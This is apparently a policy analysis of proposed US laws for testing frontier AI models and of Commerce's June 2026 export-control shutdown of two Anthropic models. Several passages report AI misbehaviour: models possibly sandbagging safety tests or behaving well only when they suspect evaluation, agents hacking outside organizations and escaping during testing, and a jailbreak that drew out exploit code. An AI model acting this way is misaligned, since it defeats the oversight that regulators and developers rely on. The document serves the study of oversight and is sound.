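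The House bill would also require developers to disclose information without a government request. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model by its release date, and large developers would normally send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to Commerce, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic's leaked bill used a similar design. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the leaked bill a variation on the FRONTIER Act that is stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

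### Deadlines, secrets and penalties

Reuters' sources only outlined the secretary's power to request proof. The three older texts show how much more detail a statute would need.

| Question | S. 3312, committee version | SB 1047 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company meet? | Commerce's testing standards | Reasonable care | Its own framework, subject to federal minimums; for very large developers, also an outside judgment that precautions are adequate |
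| Who vouches for it? | The company | A senior officer and a yearly outside auditor | A yearly outside auditor; for very large developers, also a licensed verifier |
| When does the government first hear about a model? | Up to 90 days after the assessment | Before training, through a redacted safety protocol; a compliance statement follows within 30 days after first use or release | By the day of release, or earlier through large developers' summaries of risks from internal use |
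| Can the government see trade secrets? | The company may withhold them | Yes, in the protocol and audit report | Yes, in most published documents; unclear for audit reports |
| What is the largest fine? | $300,000 or twice the product's value | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation per day |

S. 3312, SB 1047 and the House bill set no fixed deadline for a company to answer a follow-up request. S. 3312 only lets the secretary ask, while SB 1047 and the House bill's audit rules provide for access "upon request". A developer could spend weeks negotiating over what a request covers while customers were already using the model. The Senate draft would need a deadline and a penalty for missing it. It would also have to specify whether a release must wait for the answer. If it must, a request for proof would temporarily block the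 release, even if the bill put the formal blocking power elsewhere. Otherwise, the secretary would often learn about a problem after release.

Confidentiality is harder because the most useful evidence is often the most sensitive. Describing how a safeguard works could help someone defeat it, and disclosing a company's training methods could let competitors copy them. SB 1047 sensibly lets the attorney general see the complete safety protocol and audit report, and exempts both from public-records requests. Two provisions of the House bill seem to conflict. One gives the under secretary access to the auditor's report with the company's redactions. The other requires the company to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which would include the audit report. A developer that wanted to withhold something would rely on the first.

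The maximum penalties would differ widely for a developer that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model and then broke a rule for 60 days. The House bill would allow a fine of up to $60 million for that one continuing violation. SB 1047 would allow up to $100 million, but only if the violation hurt someone, damaged or stole property, or was an imminent threat to public safety. Under S. 3312, the maximum would be $1 billion if the model were worth $500 million, but the bill does not explain how to value a product. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $60 million is little more than a day's sales, so an injunction would probably worry it more than the fine. The attorney general could seek an injunction under both SB 1047 and the House bill.

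The senators would also have to decide how convincing the proof must be and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. SB 1047 requires a senior officer to sign a yearly statement that includes the risk that the company's protocol will not be enough to prevent critical harm, even if everyone follows it. An honest statement will usually admit some risk, so the secretary would need a rule for deciding how much is acceptable.

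### What a company's proof can show

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a good idea of what the secretary might receive. It runs to 186 pages and covers biological and chemical weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It might, for example, sabotage research or deliberately underperform on a safety test.

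The report makes eight main claims about misalignment. The first two are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide from Anthropic and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The third is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all its behavior and that Anthropic doesn't know about. The report supports the third claim with evidence from earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behavior, the methods used to train the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. Other claims concern monitoring and the chance of stopping harm before it becomes catastrophic.

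None of the four kinds of evidence for the third claim is decisive alone. The report treats each as making severe hidden misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". How much they prove together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If the misses were independent, all four would miss it only once in 625 times. But if a model could tell when it was being tested and behaved well for that reason, several might miss it at once, and the true figure could be much closer to one in five. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the chance that abilities will change suddenly as models get bigger.

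In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

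This creates a problem for a duty of care, which concerns the steps a company takes, because METR's agreement did not rest mainly on Anthropic's steps. A company with poor precautions can have a safe model because the model is too weak to do much damage, and a company that takes every sensible precaution can still have a dangerous one. A secretary who asks for proof of reasonable steps might therefore be satisfied with the company whose model is dangerous and dissatisfied with the one whose model is safe. And if a model is safe mainly because it is weak, the company will need new proof when it trains a stronger one.

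The effect of a verdict like METR's would depend on the standard of proof. Anthropic would pass if the law required only the most likely answer, but it would fail on this part of the report if it had to rule out catastrophe with confidence. Under SB 1047, a court would count METR's criticism against the company when considering how rigorously it had investigated the risk, but could still find that it had taken reasonable care. A standard that accepted any well-written argument would achieve little, while the strictest standard would be hard for any developer to meet with current methods and might amount to a ban on new frontier models.

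METR's conclusions also depended on its access to the internal version of Anthropic's report. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on that version and called their work "relatively lightweight". Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been more reassured than METR was, which is a good argument for giving the secretary the complete document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither.

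METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much greater access, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An auditor under the House bill would face this kind of dispute, because the auditor's main task is to check whether a company followed its framework, and a framework's stricter rules may apply only once a model has crossed a threshold.

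The public could check much less of this later work. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A government with a legal right to the evidence would not face the same redactions, but it would still have to interpret the evidence. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

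The science may be too young for anything better. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra also points out that companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. If that is right, the secretary could verify that a company ran its tests, kept its monitors on and followed its plan, but not yet that these steps were enough to prevent a loss of control.

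Misalignment may lie outside the Senate draft's scope. If the bill covers only the biological and nuclear threats that Cruz named, the secretary could demand the evidence on biological weapons in a report like Anthropic's but might have no right to the part that METR reviewed in October. If the draft uses "catastrophic risks" in the broader sense that the aides suggested, the secretary could demand both. The evidence on weapons would probably be easier to judge, because testers can measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a pathogen without having to work out how it would behave without signs that it was being monitored.

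## Government testing and the dispute over who does it

Rozen's sources said the commerce secretary could also send government auditors to test companies' products, rather than relying only on the companies' own proof. Auditors who run a model themselves can try things the company never tried, which its own report would not cover.

Nobody has reported whether the secretary could send auditors at any time or only after finding a company's proof inadequate. It is also unclear how much of a model the auditors could see, or what would happen if a company refused them entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. Congress could avoid many disputes over entry by requiring developers to hand over the model and fining those that don't, as one rival bill does.

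### What a tester needs

Testing before release matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't take back the copies. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still add filters or shut it down after a bad result, though someone may already have gotten dangerous help by then.

The auditors would need a version of the model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add separate filters that screen questions and answers. An auditor who asks the commercial version how to make a pathogen may get only a refusal, which reveals little about the model's knowledge. The unprotected version shows what someone could get by stealing the weights or finding a way around the safeguards. Auditors also need the commercial version to find out how hard its safeguards are to defeat. A model with extensive knowledge of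 pathogens might be safe to offer behind strong filters but unsafe to release as open weights, because people who download the weights can train the refusals away.

Testers with the weights could also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. But a government copy of the weights would be one more target for foreign spies. Testing on the company's computers avoids the extra copy, but the company might then see the testers' questions, some of which would be classified.

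This problem is worst for nuclear weapons. To tell whether a model has answered a question about weapon design correctly, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is often secret. Only people with security clearances can write such questions and mark the answers.

Testers must also contain the model. Taylor (2026) writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside organizations during testing. A government laboratory running an unprotected model would face the same risk, and would probably have less experience with the model than its developer.

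How long a test takes depends on what it measures. Software can put thousands of written questions to a model in a day. Experts trying to break the model's safeguards may need weeks, and a trial of whether it helps people do real laboratory work can take months. CAISI had two weeks with GPT-5.6, which was enough for written questions and some expert probing but not for a laboratory trial.

### The testers Commerce already has

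CAISI tests models only by agreement. In August 2024, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the new institute in fiscal year 2024. The bill to give CAISI $300 million over three years would provide ten times that amount each year.

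Taylor, who established the center and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argues that AI's abilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. Taylor wants the tests to be public and standardized so that outsiders can interpret the results. A company challenging a blocked release could then rerun the test, and a judge could examine it. But developers can train their models on public questions, and a good public test of weapons knowledge might teach people about weapons. For biological and nuclear threats, the ones Cruz named, at least part of the testing would have to be secret.

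Outside groups also want testers that companies don't choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund them, arguing that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. That is overstated, because CAISI and its British counterpart also test models, though CAISI can do so only with the companies' permission.

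The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill introduced in February by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would put that arrangement into law, giving CAISI a statutory basis and having it develop voluntary testing standards. Cantwell cosponsored the bill, but by October she was calling for mandatory standards.

### Cantwell's case for the national laboratories

In the September post that Rozen quoted, Cantwell called for scientists and experts at "our national laboratories" to test the most powerful models. Most of these government research centers belong to the Energy Department, and some design nuclear weapons. The laboratories already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, which Commerce would otherwise have to acquire or borrow.

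Cantwell had argued this at greater length at a hearing a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* records her exchange with Asad Ramzanali, an AI policy director at Vanderbilt University. Ramzanali said the government should use the biologists and nuclear weapons experts it employs to identify coming threats. Cantwell and Ramzanali both rejected self-certification. Ramzanali added that no other field answers safety and security concerns this large with "paperwork".

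Cars are a partial counterexample, since American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. But a faulty car can't cause an epidemic, and the government can order a recall. Cantwell's objection also applies to S. 3312, the self-certification bill that the Commerce Committee approved in 2024 while she chaired it.

According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the framework that Cantwell published on October 7 would have NIST and other agencies write measurable safety standards, and would bar developers from releasing a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the government and outside groups would both test models continuously.

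A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while outside testers might be well suited to checking whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division is sensible because the first job depends on secrets the government holds, and the second on research done mostly at companies and nonprofits such as METR.

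The framework has no legislative text, and the aide said enforcement was still undecided but could include civil or criminal penalties. A bill based on it would also have to settle who directs the laboratories, which answer to the energy secretary. If the bill gave testing powers only to the commerce secretary, it would have to let Commerce use the laboratories' staff or require the Energy Department to help.

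### Hawley and Blumenthal's Energy Department program

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the energy secretary sole responsibility for testing and 90 days to set up a program. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, which could include a system's code, training data, weights and design details.

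The program would offer standardized, classified tests. Its red teams, the experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated malicious actors. They would try at least as hard to get around safeguards as the program expects real attackers to try. Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks.

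Like the House bill, S. 2938 covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it has no revenue or spending threshold. It also covers anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system. The House bill and the state laws probably would not cover the company in the earlier example that fine-tuned a Chinese model, but S. 2938 would if the company's changes were substantial.

The duty to take part applies as soon as a developer takes steps to start a training run, so testers could ask for material long before release. The bill defines deployment as giving people outside the developer access to a system, so its ban on deployment would not stop a company from using a model internally.

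The ban is also weaker than press coverage suggests. Under the text, a developer that is taking part in the program and has supplied what the secretary requested may deploy its system. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* instead describes systems as sidelined until the developer shows that its product complies with the program. The bill sets no passing score for any test, so a developer could cooperate fully, get a report that its model gives excellent help with biological weapons, and release the model the next day. The bill also sets no waiting period, so the developer would not have to wait for testing to finish.

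The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later decisions. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and update it every year. The program would also develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, an AI at least as capable as people at most tasks and potentially able to alter itself to escape control. The bill names nationalization as one option. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

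The draft doesn't authorize any money for this work, which must cover a very broad range of events, including threats to critical infrastructure, a "significant erosion" of healthy labor markets, and any AI system behaving contrary to its instructions. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that answers in French after a user asks for English would count as a loss-of-control scenario. Unless the secretary sets priorities quickly, staff with weapons expertise could end up studying employment.

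Hawley and Blumenthal argue that companies can't be left to check themselves. FedScoop reported that when they introduced the bill in September 2025, Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. A year later the senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter, in which they cite attacks by rogue agents and write, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." The bill went first to the Commerce Committee, so its progress depended largely on Cruz.

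### The safety board bill that Cruz blocked

A bill from Democrats Mark Warner of Virginia, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department. It would also require companies to give government reviewers access to every new frontier model 45 days before release (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

Warner had introduced a related bill in July. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST, but developers would give a model's weights to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, at least 21 days before release (PolicyRisk, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, 2026). The text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by its performance on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. It could therefore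 cover a small company's dangerous model, unlike the House bill and the state laws. It also covers models that someone "could" modify to perform well at such tasks, which developers might find hard to judge in advance.

On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the board bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that, according to Warner's office, Cruz objected. Such requests rarely succeed for disputed bills, so the objection is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for this one. It put Cruz on record against passing a mandatory review that day, while he was negotiating a different bill.

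Schatz told Grube that AI agents were already escaping and causing real harm, and that AI developers should not regulate themselves. Around the same time, Cruz said that "independent judges" should have a role in AI safety and that a federal standard must deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call.

| Proposal | Who tests | When | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
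| Senate draft, as reported | Auditors sent by the commerce secretary | Unknown; Thune described testing before release as optional | Unknown, but the government could block an unsafe model |
| Cantwell's framework | Federal agencies and outside groups | Before release and continuously | An independent audit confirms that the model meets federal standards |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | From the start of training | The developer takes part and supplies what the secretary requests |
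| Warner's July bill | The NSA | At least 21 days before release | The developer registers the model and provides its weights |
| Safety board bill | Reviewers for a board under Commerce | 45 days before release | The developer shares the model |

Republican leaders who oppose mandatory testing mainly worry about delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules (Solender). The Trump administration preferred the voluntary framework, which it had completed by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

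If a new model would bring in $5 billion a year, or about $13.7 million a day, waiting 45 days would cost its developer more than $600 million in sales. Fines alone might not make such a company wait or cooperate. S. 2938 sets a minimum of $1 million a day, and Warner's July bill sets $100,000, both far below what the company would earn by releasing the model anyway. S. 2938 has no maximum, so a larger fine would be possible. But for a start-up with $30 million in yearly revenue, even S. 2938's minimum fine would exceed a year's revenue in 31 days.

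Permanent inspectors could reduce the delay, because much of the testing could be finished by the time a model was ready. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would place federal examiners inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, to review safeguards while models are being built. NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies would define hazard levels, as the government already does for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Permanent inspection would need more staff than occasional visits, and examiners who spent years inside one company might come to share its view of what was safe.

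### How far a test can justify a block

A high score on a biology exam doesn't prove that a model would help someone make a pathogen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this more directly with 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned some to work with AI models and the others to use the internet without them. Together, the tasks modeled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

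Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

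The trial gives government testers a reason not to block a model because of written tests alone. Models of that period did very well on written biology questions, yet most people who used them failed in the laboratory. The trial's comparison with the internet is also relevant to a law like the FRONTIER Act, which has an exclusion for information available elsewhere.

The trial doesn't show that AI help is harmless. So few people finished that a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the completion rate more than half the time. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist stuck on one difficult step might benefit much more. The models were from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. A new trial for each model would be hard to fit into a review period, since this one took about eight weeks in the laboratory, longer than the 45 days in the safety board bill.

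With a result like this, the decision would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The trial would not justify a block if the government had to show that a model gives terrorists significant help. But because the trial can't rule out a substantial effect, it also would not clear the model if the company had to show that there is no such help. The reports on the Senate draft don't establish which side would bear the burden.

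The bigger problem for tests of a model's behavior is that the model may recognize them, as Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

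Suppose an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A well-behaved model always passes a test, while a misaligned model passes 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test. If a misaligned model never suspected a test, a pass would lower the official's estimate from 10% to about 2%. But if it suspected a test 96% of the time, and always behaved well when it did, a pass would lower the estimate only to 9.7%.

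Running more tests would help. On the same assumptions, 50 unrelated tests would have about an 80% chance of catching the misaligned model at least once. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the highest-stakes scenarios are likely to look the most artificial. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so testers can't assume that a model hasn't recognized a test just because its visible reasoning doesn't mention one.

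The 96% figure is not evidence that the model was hiding anything. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced of it, and can still behave exactly as it would elsewhere. The finding also matters less for tests of ability. A model might deliberately do badly on a biology exam, but a correct and dangerous answer shows that it has the knowledge, whether or not it suspected a test.

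A government tester could therefore make a stronger case for blocking a model after a bad result than for clearing one after a good result. A developer could still dispute a bad result about a model's behavior. If the model broke out of a simulated network, for example, the developer could argue that it had recognized the simulation and would not have attacked a real network. The Hugging Face break-in makes that argument harder to accept, because the agents involved attacked a real company during an evaluation.

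## How Commerce stopped two models in June 2026 under existing law

The federal government has already used existing law to take two leading American models off the market. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer within hours. The controls lasted until June 30.

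### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

On June 2, ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received the model. The public would get it after those partners, so the public release could come more than 30 days after the government first got access. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

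The order gave Commerce only an advisory role, through NIST. It also stated that its section on frontier models did not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but that limit applies only to that section. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Commerce soon used one of them.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defense. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

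Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Senior officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the models voluntarily, but he refused. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

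The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes former White House AI czar David Sacks, who said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the results as a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. In Anthropic's later tests, models including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had a stake in these results, but its claims are specific, and the government does not appear to have published a technical rebuttal.

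That defense would probably fail under the FRONTIER Act, whose exclusion for information available elsewhere does not cover other foundation models such as GPT-5.5.

Two weeks later the government intervened before a launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. This was the first time an American company had received such a request before a release. The next day OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The wider release followed about two weeks later.

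Also on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

The conditions for that release changed during the negotiations. Lau and colleagues write that White House officials had first told WIRED that Anthropic must guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts said this might be impossible. In the end, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed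 that they were extremely strong.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, computing power and quick warnings of serious jailbreaks. In his final letter, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Under the June 2 order, a company could decline this kind of cooperation without penalty, but Anthropic now risked another shutdown if it stopped cooperating.

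### How a limit on exports reached Americans

Export controls cover information as well as goods. Under Commerce's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents. If using Fable counted as receiving controlled technology, Anthropic would need a license to serve a German exchange student in Boston, but not to serve an American.

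Commerce can impose such a requirement without first publishing a rule. It privately notifies one company, in an "is informed" letter, that the company needs a license from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

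Commerce therefore never ordered Anthropic to stop serving Americans. Anthropic cut them off because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time and the letter took effect immediately. A developer that checked passports when customers signed up could have kept its model running for citizens and permanent residents, and the government would have needed some other power to stop that service.

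The letter cited two provisions. The first is a regulation on exports that might serve military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the first an odd choice, because the letter applied to foreigners from every country and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

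It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce wrote in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside its export regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use.

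One of Commerce's two reasonable replies is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, so access can gradually give the technology away. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that people can also reverse engineer finished software, yet Commerce's deemed-export rule exempts it.

The other reply is that some answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop controlled items, which might include instructions for building a hacking tool. This argument would justify keeping those answers from foreigners, but it would justify denying foreigners the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

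Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which examines the provisions Commerce cited, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The essay's assessment rests on better evidence and suggests that Commerce could lose if a court ruled on the legal question.

### Notice, appeal and the Legion LegalTech lawsuit

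Officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, but the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company wrote that the government had offered only verbal evidence. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they also asked whether Anthropic had seen the facts and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the controls.

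A company that receives such a letter can apply for a license or appeal within the Commerce Department. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the department suspends it. Challenging the restriction in court is harder than challenging most federal decisions, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, but complied and negotiated.

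One affected company, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal district court in Washington on June 23. The legal technology firm claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its developers in Canada. It also disputed that using a model in the cloud is a release of technology, and argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, a category that Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions.

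Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little for a judge to order. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, though Legion could argue that Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose it. No ruling appears to have surfaced by early December. If none comes, Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer even though no court had decided whether the first was legal.

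### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not reveal the contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on the framework agreed to it, and that much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

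Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, as it does for tests of weapons knowledge, but not for the procedure. Without revealing any questions, the government could publish who makes each decision, how long a review takes and how a company can object. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the June order classified the test and the threshold for covered models but not the framework.

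Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, asked the administration in August what standards it uses to judge a model a national security risk, what legal authority it has and what recourse companies have. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

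In mid-September, Speaker Mike Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. AI executives signed an accord with Trump at the end of the month. An accord may commit companies to more than the framework does, but it can't give Commerce powers that Congress has not granted or give courts a power of review that Congress has withheld. It also doesn't bind developers that did not sign.

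### Enough power already, or a licensing system?

Trump argued in September that no new law was necessary. In a post quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". The June shutdown gives this claim considerable support. A single letter removed two of the world's most capable models in an evening, faster than any procedure with auditors and judges is likely to work. The threat of prosecution helped, since a willful violation of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

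But export law controls who receives a technology, so it is poorly suited to dangers that don't involve foreigners. If a developer could verify its customers' citizenship, export law would not keep an American who was planning an attack from using its model. It would also do little about a model that escapes during a test on its developer's own computers, as happened that summer. Commerce's regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so a letter would probably come too late to restrict a model whose weights anyone could download. The criminal laws that the June order directs prosecutors to prioritize mainly concern people who use AI for hacking, and they apply only after someone has broken the law.

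Adam Conner, a technology policy expert at the liberal Center for American Progress, sees the same events as the start of an unauthorized licensing system. The October analysis in Lawfare also calls it a licensing system in its title. Conner's August article for the center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that no single step created the system, but that the administration now sets the standards for new models, decides who gets them early and influences when the public does. Conner considers the scheme "voluntary" in name only because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

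*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release. Earlier, when Trump signed the June order, the post's author predicted that it would lead to involuntary preapproval.

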